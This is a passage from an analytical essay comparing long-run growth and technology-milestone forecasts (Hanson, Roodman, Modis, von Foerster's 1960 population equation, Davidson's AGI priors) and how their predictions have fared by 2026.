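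The fit supplies the transition dates, so Hanson doesn't have to choose between the first cultivated cereals and the end of domestication. But he still needs a rule for dating each transition, and his rule, "when the new mode became the largest part", gives late dates. It puts farming thousands of years later than Goth does and industry in 2020. Hanson admits this last date makes no sense if the modes are literally farming and industry, because much of the non-farming economy would have to belong to the old mode.

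### Extrapolating to the next mode

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that the speed-up between modes and the amount of growth within a mode will resemble past values. He adds one earlier mode for comparison, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

| Forecast | Four-part sum | Three-mode CES |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the next mode | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
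| Date, if industry adds as much growth as an earlier output mode | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Date, if industry adds as much growth as the brain mode | 2162 | 2072 |

Two of the CES dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. He then tried counting only the doublings of each mode's own part while that part was the largest. This gives 2067 or 2075, or 2120 from the brain mode.

The forecasts depend heavily on whether the Industrial Revolution is treated as one transition or two. The four-part sum has two, in 1730 and 1903, with speed-ups of about 15 and 4. If the next speed-up matches one of these, output will double every one to four years. Merging the two transitions gives a single speed-up of 860/15, or about 57, and repeating that gives a doubling time of about three months. The CES version also has a single transition, but it gives a doubling time of two weeks. Hanson thinks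 the unnamed mode may exist only because a plain sum can't produce a slow transition. That is plausible, but the two versions fit too similarly to confirm it, with an average error of 1.8% for the four-part sum and 1.7% for the CES version.

The models differ more in their predictions. Using only data up to 1900, the four-part sum predicts 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in Hanson's data. The CES version predicts 22-fold growth, mainly because it moves the industrial transition from 2020 to 2060.

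The years since Hanson wrote provide a second test. His published constants imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 in the CES version and 2.4-fold in the four-part sum. In Roodman's figures, it doubled. These figures aren't quite comparable, because De Long added an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods, and Hanson's series appears to include it. Continuing that allowance at the same rate raises actual growth to about 2.3-fold. The four-part sum was therefore closer in this test too, although Hanson prefers the CES version, which forecasts a doubling time of two weeks.

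The brain mode is the hardest to justify. Hanson himself says brain size isn't obviously a kind of output. Without this mode, the CES version has only two speed-ups to extrapolate from, compared with Goth's single ratio.

### Continuous acceleration

Roodman's model starts from a simple relationship between the size of the economy, Y, and its growth rate:

growth rate = sY^B.

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output follows a hyperbola like the one Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960.

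With data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by nearly half, so the next doubling takes 0.68 times as long. If doublings are treated as events, they follow a constant-ratio trend with r = 0.68. Counting tenfold increases instead lowers r to 0.28 but doesn't change the forecast singularity date, which is the main advantage over an event list.

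Roodman's plain-language account for Open Philanthropy explains why a larger economy might grow faster. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. If each input doubles over a generation, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skill, and better technology makes each unit twice as productive. The economy can then reinvest four times as much. This adds four units to each input, tripling it from two to six, and output rises ninefold. Technology causes the acceleration, because any number of people can use the same idea at once.

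The full model adds decay and chance:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW.

The first term is growth from reinvestment. In the second, δ is slightly negative and represents losses such as forgotten skills. The last term adds a random shock at every moment, and σ sets its size. Shocks have lasting effects, because an economy that shrinks in a plague also grows more slowly afterwards. In one of twenty simulated histories, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, while in others this hasn't happened by AD 5000.

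Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives only about a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output stays finite. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He doesn't believe output will become infinite, and reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests.

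The actual history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which looks like an excellent fit. The model does worse on a harder test, which is to fit it only to earlier data and use it to predict what comes next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions from data up to 1700, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all between about the 20th and 30th percentiles. If the model were right, such surprises would be scattered at random, but they come in runs, first of unexpectedly fast growth and then of unexpectedly slow growth.

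### How much of the data is assumption

For most of history, the output figures are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income. Roodman sets income per person at $400 a year (in 1990 dollars) in 10,000 BC and earlier. From AD 1 he uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Where these have gaps before 1500, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1, his output series rises 49-fold, mostly because population rises 42-fold. The assumption that income follows population also produces at least one doubtful result, a slight fall in average income between 1300 and 1400, whereas historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

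The population figures are uncertain too. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas Roodman relies on for 10,000 BC to 1400, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because compilers have copied and adjusted each other's numbers, much as the makers of event lists did. Roodman takes his error ranges from a climate-modelling database. They are 100% in 10,000 BC, 75% in AD 1, 25% in 1700 and 1% in 2000.

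De Long estimated ancient incomes by taking the relationship between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and applying it to the distant past. His estimates show income rising by about a fifth between AD 1 and 1000 and hardly at all over the next five centuries. Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall in the first period and a substantial rise in the second.

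Hanson's hunting mode depends on even less data, since he has only two population figures from before 10,000 BC. The first, ten thousand people in 2 million BC, comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of living people, and Roodman points out that many more people may have been alive at the time. The second, half a million people in about 750,000 BC, seems to contain an arithmetical error, because the area and population density in the original paper give 9.65 million.

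Even so, the doubling time of the hunting mode holds up fairly well. Roodman uses older estimates, which rise from 125,000 people in 1 million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC. That is five doublings of about 200,000 years each, close to Hanson's 224,000. Growth was far slower in the Stone Age than it is now, and no plausible correction would change that. The data are much less reliable about the path of growth between then and now, where the two models disagree.

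### Phases or smooth acceleration?

Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, which it defines as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, describes this disagreement. If Roodman is right, growth should have accelerated gradually over thousands of years. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report, has proposed instead that growth rose in one slow step between about 1500 and 1900. The report accepts that the ancient data are so poor that growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600.

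The next table compares the time output took to double in Roodman's data with the doubling time each model implies. The last two columns are recalculated from the published constants, and the smooth curve leaves out decay and random shocks.

| Period | Roodman's data (years) | Hanson's CES modes (years) | Smooth curve ending in 2047 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000–3000 BC | 1,290 | 1,160 | 2,290 |
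| 3000–1000 BC | 1,050 | 920 | 1,520 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 550 | 910 | 960 |
| AD 1–1000 | 1,630 | 910 | 570 |
| 1000–1500 | 420 | 800 | 290 |
| 1500–1700 | 370 | 280 | 170 |

Hanson's modes are typically off by a factor of about 1.5 and the smooth curve by about 1.9. But Hanson's model should fit better, because it has eight adjustable constants and the smooth curve has only three. Hanson reports a similar contrast for the whole series, with an average error of 10% for the best hyperbola and less than 2% for his own models.

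Lowering the estimate of output in AD 1 by 40%, well inside its error range, lengthens the doubling time for the previous thousand years to about 920 years and shortens the doubling time for the next thousand to about 740. Doubling times then get shorter in every row, as they should if growth accelerated smoothly. The data can't show which of the two views is right, because the pattern depends so much on one uncertain number.

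Growth in the nineteenth century is clearer evidence for distinct phases, because Roodman's model fails to predict it. Roodman describes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as "gentle ripples" on his chart, but the chart uses logarithmic scales on both axes, which make most departures from a trend look small. Open Philanthropy adds that most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change around the Industrial Revolution.

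The best evidence for the mechanism behind smooth acceleration, that more people produce more innovation, comes from regional levels of technology rather than output data. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from each other after about 10,000 BC: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their levels of technology in 1500 were in exactly the same order as their starting populations, a match that would happen by chance only once in 120 times. However, the larger regions also had more land and a greater variety of plants and animals, so population may not be the whole explanation. A link between population and innovation is also compatible with growth in distinct phases. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size.

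If growth accelerates smoothly, the acceleration should be visible in growth figures decades before any explosion, so today's slow growth counts against an early date. A new growth mode, by contrast, can stay hidden for much longer. In Hanson's illustration, it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

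### Steady growth since 1900

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, with no lasting acceleration. World output kept accelerating for longer, partly because poorer countries were catching up, but since about 1970 it has also grown more slowly than Roodman's model predicts. For France, which he uses to represent the most advanced economies, every observation after 1870 falls below the model's median prediction.

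One reply is that growth has paused before. World output grew only 1.7-fold between 200 BC and AD 1000 and not at all between 1200 and 1400, but growth accelerated again after both periods. Open Philanthropy doesn't put much weight on this because output has grown more than fivefold during the current slowdown, which makes it a much longer pause than the earlier ones in a model where growth depends on the size of the economy.

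Its main reply is that the feedback loop between population and technology stopped operating in rich countries around 1880. From then on, richer families had fewer children, so extra output no longer increased the population. On this account, the theory predicts the steady growth seen since 1900, and growth would accelerate again only if something else could increase the supply of labour, such as AI systems able to replace human workers.

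This is a good explanation of the slowdown, but it undermines Roodman's date. If the trend holds only while output increases the supply of labour, we can't use it to date an explosion until we know when that condition will return. Open Philanthropy agrees that such models shouldn't be trusted by default for the period after 1880.

It also presents a version of Roodman's model that starts from the actual growth rate of about 3%, because the original predicts growth of about 7% in 2020. This change moves the median date for growth above 30% a year from 2043 to 2082 and widens the 80% range from 2034–2065 to 2035–2870. Giving less weight to ancient data moves the median to about 2090.

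### The choices that remain

Forecasters who use output data still have to choose a series, a starting point and the number of observations. Roodman reports most of the results, so readers can easily see the effect of each choice.

| Data | Median date of infinite growth |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 2073 |
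| World output from 1 million BC, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's output figures, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population | 2175 |
| World output per person | 2028 |
| French output per person | 2065 |

Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the preferred date. Moving every observation to the bottom of its error range changes the date to 2050, and moving every observation to the top changes it to 2043. Open Philanthropy says switching to other data sets also moves the date by less than five years, but replacing Roodman's output series with De Long's moves it by nine.

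**The spacing of recent data** matters more. Using annual figures after 1950 delays the projected date by 26 years, although the model should in principle handle any spacing. Roodman prefers figures ten years apart because annual ones include short-term fluctuations that may hide the long-run acceleration. The date also depends on where the series ends. It is 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so 19 more years of data delay it by 16 years.

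Choosing where the data should start again raises the question of which transitions belong. Fitted to all the annual and ancient data from 1 million BC, the model gives our ancestors a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because he thinks language had by then changed how ideas spread, and Open Philanthropy adds that people couldn't accumulate much capital before they settled down. Both arguments are sensible, but they treat language or settlement as a break between eras, and the model is meant to have no such breaks. Starting much later weakens the forecast. When Open Philanthropy refitted the model to shorter series, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 was still better than even with data from 1300 onwards, but not with data from 1600 onwards.

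**The size of the next event** is also an open question. Open Philanthropy's threshold is growth of 30% a year, which doubles output about every two years and eight months. The slowest growth Hanson forecasts, a doubling every four years, would fall short of that threshold but would still be the fastest sustained growth in the history of the world economy.

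## How forecasts from event trends have turned out

Several of the dates in these forecasts have passed, so we can check the predictions made for them. Population and output are fairly easy to check because statistical agencies publish new figures every year. Milestones are harder because somebody has to decide whether and when each one happened.

### Modis's milestones since the Internet

Modis's 2002 exponential fit put the next three milestones after the Internet in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while his logistic fit put the first around 2033. In a 2020 update, Modis reported that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared, which he took as confirmation that the idea of a singularity is unnecessary. His later paper on entropy and complexity raised the number of milestones due by then from three to five, adding ones in 2020 and 2021, and moved the first from 2008 to 2009. Modis still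 counted none of the five, finding many small milestones but "nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy".

Modis was judging his own forecasts and had preferred the logistic from the start, but his verdict on the exponential is hard to dispute. The exponential required five changes as important as the Internet within 26 years, the last two only a year apart.

The logistic forecast was so vague that either a Mars landing or an ecological disaster could fulfil it, which makes it difficult to get wrong. For the 2033 milestone, Modis suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. For the next, in 2078, he suggested teleportation or the creation of life. He also mentioned two undated future milestones from Paul Boyer's list. In the first, humans devastate other species and the environment, and in the second,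 humans disappear.

In 2025, Modis counted AI as the next milestone after the Internet, dated it to 2023 and noted that it had come ten years earlier than his logistic curve predicted. He refitted the curve, which moved the following milestone to 2050–2052. By these dates, AI came 28 years after the Internet. The logistic's prediction of 38 years was closer than the exponential's 13 or 14.

The logistic did worse on its central claim, that change was about to slow down. The 2002 curve put the Internet at the peak, so AI should have added less complexity than the Internet did. After the refit, the Internet comes slightly before the peak and AI adds slightly more. The refit therefore delays the predicted slowdown by one milestone, and nobody can test the new prediction until the next milestone occurs, because the length of AI's interval is unknown until then. Modis is also more cautious in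 his 2026 article, which calls the decline "possible" in its title and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue.

The expected contents of the milestones changed too. Once AI counted as a milestone by itself, nanotechnology and bioengineering moved from the 2033 cluster to the 2050 cluster, where neuroscience and quantum computing joined them. Modis could instead have waited before counting AI separately. If robotics and bioengineering had made great advances around 2033, he could have merged them with AI into one milestone, as he did with electricity, cars and aircraft, and the logistic forecast would have been exactly right.

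The next table shows how the results depend on what the judge counts.

| Milestones counted after the Internet | Exponential (2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021) | Logistic (2033, 2078) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Wrong, with five missing | Undecided until the 2030s |
| AI, dated 2023 | Wrong, with four missing | First milestone ten years early |
| AI merged with later advances, dated 2033 | Wrong | First milestone correct |
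| Smartphone, dated 2007, and AI, dated 2023 | First milestone two years early, then wrong | Milestones 26 and 55 years early |

The exponential forecast fails in every row, so its failure doesn't depend on Modis's judgement. The logistic forecast is right, wrong or undecided depending on the row. Even the rule for dating milestones could change the logistic result, because dating them by first invention would put AI in the twentieth century, before the Internet, and leave no milestone since 1995.

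### Does AI count by late 2026?

Modis dates a milestone to when it began to affect society significantly. By that rule, 2023 is a reasonable date for AI, though stricter criteria give different dates.

One test is wide adoption. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Large firms are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. AI passes this test if a large and growing minority of firms counts as wide adoption, but not if most firms have to use it.

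The evidence is mixed on a second criterion, a measured effect on output or productivity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Similarly, in McKinsey's survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37% while the use of agents spread. AI has clearly changed how much some people produce, but these results don't establish an effect on the output of the whole economy.

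AI does not yet meet the third criterion, a transition on the scale of industrialisation. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Even if AI caused all of that gap, it would be small compared with the movement of most workers out of farming. The world economy has recently grown at about a tenth of the 30% a year that Open Philanthropy uses as its threshold for explosive growth.

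These answers could change with how events are chosen and dated, even if AI arrived no later. Steam raised productivity only after 1830, so someone applying the second criterion in 1800 would have left it off the list. If AI transforms the economy, historians might date the event to 2023, when people first noticed it, or to the year its effect showed up in output. A forecaster who uses the later date can't yet say whether the logistic's forecast of 2033 was right.

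### The population equation of 1960

World population gives a cleaner test, because nobody has to choose the events. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an equation in *Science* that put the singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a jar, can cooperate, so a larger population may overcome more of the limits on its growth. They fitted the resulting hyperbola to 24 estimates covering about 2,000 years:

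N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that each doubling takes about half the time remaining. The curve had a root-mean-square error of about 7% against the historical estimates, and the stated error on the date was ±5.5 years.

The authors also argued that the date was stable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. But according to an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, described in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), someone extrapolating Neolithic trends in 200 BC would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000.

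The table compares the equation with rounded UN estimates. The growth figures use unrounded populations.

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Growth over previous decade, equation | Growth over previous decade, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 17% | 23% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 21% | 20% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 27% | 20% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 37% | 16% |
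| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 59% | 14% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 143% | 12% |

For three decades, the equation's main fault was predicting too few people. It still predicted population better than conventional projections, which according to Birchenall repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Stuart Umpleby's website lists follow-up articles in *Science*, including James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* in 1975 and, in 1987, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

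Accounts differ on when the equation failed. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that Birchenall told ABC News the equation's figures made sense until around the 1980s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that population began to fall behind around 1993. However, Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the singularity date. The equation gives about 5.6 billion people for 1994, very close to the actual number, so the last two accounts disagree by only a year or two.

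The growth rate explains the earlier date. Population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, when the equation predicted only about 1.6%, so the actual population moved above the predicted total. Growth fell below the predicted rate in the 1970s, but the population stayed above the predicted total until the mid-1990s. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the trend was intact for about 20 years after it had broken.

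The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The global birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster's equation has no term for people choosing smaller families as they become richer and more of their children survive.

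The world now has about 8.3 billion people. The UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall slightly to about 10.2 billion by the end of the century, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026). The stated error on the singularity date runs until 2032, but the forecast is still wrong with that date, because the equation would give well over 25 billion people today.

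### What this means for 2027 and 2029

Korotayev treats the population equation as support for a general law of accelerating evolution and for his own hyperbolas, which give singularity dates of 2027 and 2029. The population curve fit two thousand years of data closely and then did well on three decades of new data, but it has since failed. His hyperbolas have a high R² but have never passed a comparable test on new data.

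*End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the population equation, suggests setting the singularity to about 2100 and the exponent to 1.17, which it calls a "reasonably nice fit". The fit is judged only by eye, but it illustrates how loosely such data determine the date, as does the wide range of dates that fit Modis's list.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* offers a good objection to assuming that the other curves will fail because the population curve did. It argues that it is a mistake to attribute the population and milestone hyperbolas to the same process. In the population model, the number of people follows a hyperbola, and only interactions between pairs are needed. In the milestone model, the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola, and combinations of every size are used. If this is right, falling birth rates needn't slow the milestones, but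 the resemblance between the curves also no longer supports Korotayev's argument. If population does drive innovation, however, the milestone rate should have fallen below its hyperbola as population fell below its own.

The milestone hyperbola makes predictions that we can already check. Starting from the Internet in 1995, Korotayev's formula for Modis's list puts the next milestones in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis counts only one milestone in that period. Deep learning, mRNA vaccines, chatbots and AI agents arrived at roughly suitable times, but treating each as a milestone would require a much lower threshold than the one under which electricity, cars and aircraft count as a single milestone.

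Korotayev expects change to slow down after the singularity date, so an uneventful 2027 or 2029 wouldn't refute him, but the population record gives his reading little support. The percentage growth rate of population peaked in 1963, and the curve that Modis fitted to population since 1950 has its largest yearly increase in 1997, both decades before the singularity date. A hyperbola can closely fit the period before a slowdown and still give the wrong date for the slowdown.

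### How to score the next forecast

The population forecast was easy to score because other people were already measuring population, but it isn't clear that von Foerster meant it as a forecast. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to attract attention. But he defended it earnestly in *Science*. According to MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, von Foerster once wrote a withering reply to a letter he took for criticism, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke.

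The 1960 article also recommended cutting the birth rate by about half to avoid the singularity. The rate has since fallen by roughly that much, though largely through families' own choices. The equation failed as a prediction that the old trend would continue, but the fall in births didn't refute it as a statement of what would happen if the trend did continue. Forecasters should therefore state which kind of claim they are making before anyone scores it.

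For milestones, the forecaster also has to decide before the forecast date what counts as an event, how to date it and who will judge whether it happened. Modis's forecast for 2050 shows what this would involve.

The definition should give a minimum size, such as a measured effect on named indicators at least as large as the Internet's, and a rule for when to merge related developments into one milestone. If AI systems design new medicines in the 2040s, a judge could call that a milestone in bioengineering or a later stage of the AI milestone from 2023. Either answer would be consistent with Modis's own practice, since he listed the structure of DNA and the sequencing of the genome in separate milestones.

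The dating rule should specify the evidence that sets the date, such as the first year in which half of households or firms use the technology. "When society began to feel the impact" is too vague, because a judge in 2050 could probably defend any date within a decade or two.

The forecast also needs a margin of error, because the range 2050–2052 reflects only the difference between Modis's two sets of dates. His previous forecast missed by ten years out of 38. An error of the same proportion on the new interval would be about seven years, which gives a window of roughly 2043 to 2057. If milestones came at random, on average once every 28 years, the next one after 2023 would still fall in that window about one time in five. The forecast based on a fixed number of person-years per milestone, 2044, is also inside the window, so a milestone in that period could fit both the logistic and an explanation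 based on population growth.

The forecaster should not be the judge, and the judge should not know the predicted dates if possible. A panel of historians could receive a list of candidate events since 1995, with no mention of any curve, and compare each with the Internet. One panel could do this in 2057 and another 20 years later, because the first would be more likely to overrate recent events. The forecaster should choose in advance which verdict will count.

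## What event trends can add to AI forecasts

People use the history of technology in AI forecasts in two ways. Some make the modest argument that large transitions have happened before, so one this century isn't wildly improbable. Others go further, fitting a trend to past transitions and deriving a date from it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, similarly distinguish people who think a radical transformation is inevitable from those who think it is only likely.

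They also describe an early example of the ambitious argument. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Progress was fast in 2025, but it had not accelerated as much as he predicted.

### The burden-of-proof argument

The modest argument is a reply to a sceptical one. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, sets out the sceptic's reasoning:

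1. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on which ancestors count as human.
2. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total.
3. Only one of them can be the most important, so the chance that it is this one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.
4. Anyone who thinks it is this one therefore needs extraordinary evidence.

Karnofsky objects to the third step, which treats all centuries alike. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in the rest of history, and programmable computers are less than a century old. He instead supposes a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. That is still less than a hundredth of the 15–30% chance he gives this century of being the most important, so he accepts that a burden of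 proof remains.

Goth's version needs less, because it is mainly about whether a revolution will happen this century. It rests on three premises.

**Transitions of this size have happened.** Nearly every list of transformative technologies includes farming and industry, so this holds however the other events are merged or split.

**Growth could speed up again.** Open Philanthropy argues that growth has sped up greatly in the past, and that 120 years of steady growth isn't enough to rule out another increase. As evidence against one, it cites a survey of growth forecasters, all of whom were 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey included data only for the twentieth century, and the forecasters rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

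**The chance per century isn't tiny.** Whether this premise holds depends on how the forecaster measures time. The table shows the chance of another event between now and 2100 if events arrive at random, at the average rate since farming began. One column assumes a constant rate per year, and the other a constant rate per person-year, with about 1,400 billion person-years since farming began and about 720 billion more by 2100. These are rough calculations from standard population estimates.

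| Events counted since farming | Constant rate per year | Constant rate per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 0.7% | 40% |
| Cities and writing, industry | 1.5% | 64% |
| Modis's nine later milestones | 6% | 99% |

Adding cities and writing, which eliminated the trend in Goth's calculation, at most doubles the chance here. Measuring time in person-years instead of years raises it more than 40-fold in the first two rows. The last row is for events the size of the Internet, so it provides little evidence about a transition like industrialisation.

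Person-years seem the better measure if larger populations innovate faster. But the rate is based on only one event, so a conventional 95% range for the 40% figure runs from about 1% to 94%. That is too wide to be useful as a forecast, but it still supports the modest argument, because even 1% is far above 1 in 100,000.

Fisher and Severini conclude that people who predict a transformation carry a heavy argumentative burden. They are right about anyone who calls it inevitable, but given the historical record, ordinary evidence about AI could be enough to support the weaker claim that a transformation is possible.

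### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) develops the modest approach without using an event trend. He asks what someone should believe if they know only how long people have tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much effort they have put in, and that they haven't succeeded. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

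He starts with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each year from 1956, when AI became a field of research, to 2020 counts as one failed attempt, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036.

Laplace's rule starts too high, because with yearly trials it gives AI's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year. Its results also depend on how time is divided into trials. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% with yearly trials but 99% with monthly trials, even though the research is the same.

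Davidson generalises the rule to

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α).

E(p) is the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds, and n is the number of failures so far. The first-trial probability is 1/γ, so γ is large if AGI looked hard from the start. The "number of virtual successes", α, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. He prefers α = 1, and the chance of success within the next m trials is then

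m/(γ + n + m − 1).

Setting γ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central value is 300, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of research. After 64 years without success, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. He avoids the regrouping problem by first deciding how likely success is over a long period. If he then divides years into months, he lowers the first-trial probability to match.

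The start date matters less than one might expect. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.22% if every year counts equally. But when Davidson weights the earlier years by population, they count as only 168 trials and the estimate is 2.9%.

**The definition of a trial** matters more. Davidson's second definition is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI. He assumes that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year and that AI research has grown by about 11%. At those rates, AI gets about 2.5 times as many trials per year as a typical field. The 64 past years then count as about 159 typical years, and the 16 future years as about 40. The chance by 2036 is therefore

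40/(300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8%,

nearly double the original figure. The past failures count for more as well, but with γ at 300 they don't cancel the effect of the extra future trials. His third definition, a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, gives about 15%.

**The first-trial probability** has the largest effect. A value of 1/1,000 gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/100 gives 8.9%. Davidson chooses the value by comparing AGI with four groups of cases, including mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that scientists set out to build. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) calls this choice and the adjustments for other trial definitions the most important part of the framework.

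Davidson uses a list of events for one of his four groups, technologies that transformed work and society. He assumes that there have been two and that they become more likely as technology advances faster. These assumptions cap the first-trial probability at 1/130, because AGI can't be more likely than transformative technologies in general. If the cap scales with the number of events, counting only one would lower it to 1/260, and counting four would raise it to 1/65. Davidson's central value of 1/300 is below all three caps, so regrouping the list wouldn't force him to change it.

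After combining the trial definitions and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. Karnofsky's estimates are higher, at more than 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100, but he thinks the gap is small enough that evidence about AI itself could close it.

Davidson's figures start from the end of 2020. He calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The drop shows the method's main limitation, which is that the formula counts those years only as failures to produce AGI, even though AI became far more capable during them. Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about capabilities to produce a starting point that other evidence can change.

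A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the framework useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of identical attempts. He also tried a model in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, and after about 50 years of research its yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This result does more to address doubts about the model's shape than doubts about the first-trial probability, which remains a judgement.

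### Running every defensible version

Davidson reports how his answer changes with each input. Forecasters who derive a date from an event trend should do the same. They should write down every defensible list of events, dating rule and curve, run all the combinations, and publish the full spread of dates. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. Its main benefit is that readers see results the forecaster might otherwise have left out.

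As a small example, the table shows 16 versions of a constant-ratio trend based on Modis's 14 milestones. The versions differ in how they group the transistor, the Internet and AI, whether they start with fire or agriculture, and whether they continue from the fitted line or from the latest actual interval. Merged milestones take the earliest date in their group.

| Recent milestones | Predicted dates of the next event |
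|---|---|
| Transistor, Internet and AI separate | 2028, 2033, 2035, 2037 |
| Transistor and Internet merged, AI separate | 2034, 2043, 2055, 2060 |
| Transistor separate, Internet and AI merged | 2004, 2011, 2014, 2017 |
| All three merged | 1965, 1968, 1970, 1974 |

The predicted dates for the next event run from 1965 to 2060, a much wider spread than changing one entry at a time produced. All eight versions that count AI as a separate milestone give a future date. The other eight give dates that have already passed without the predicted event, so the trend has failed in those versions. The constant-ratio trend therefore predicts a future event only if the forecaster has already decided that AI is a new milestone, which is a large part of what a forecast about AI should help to settle.

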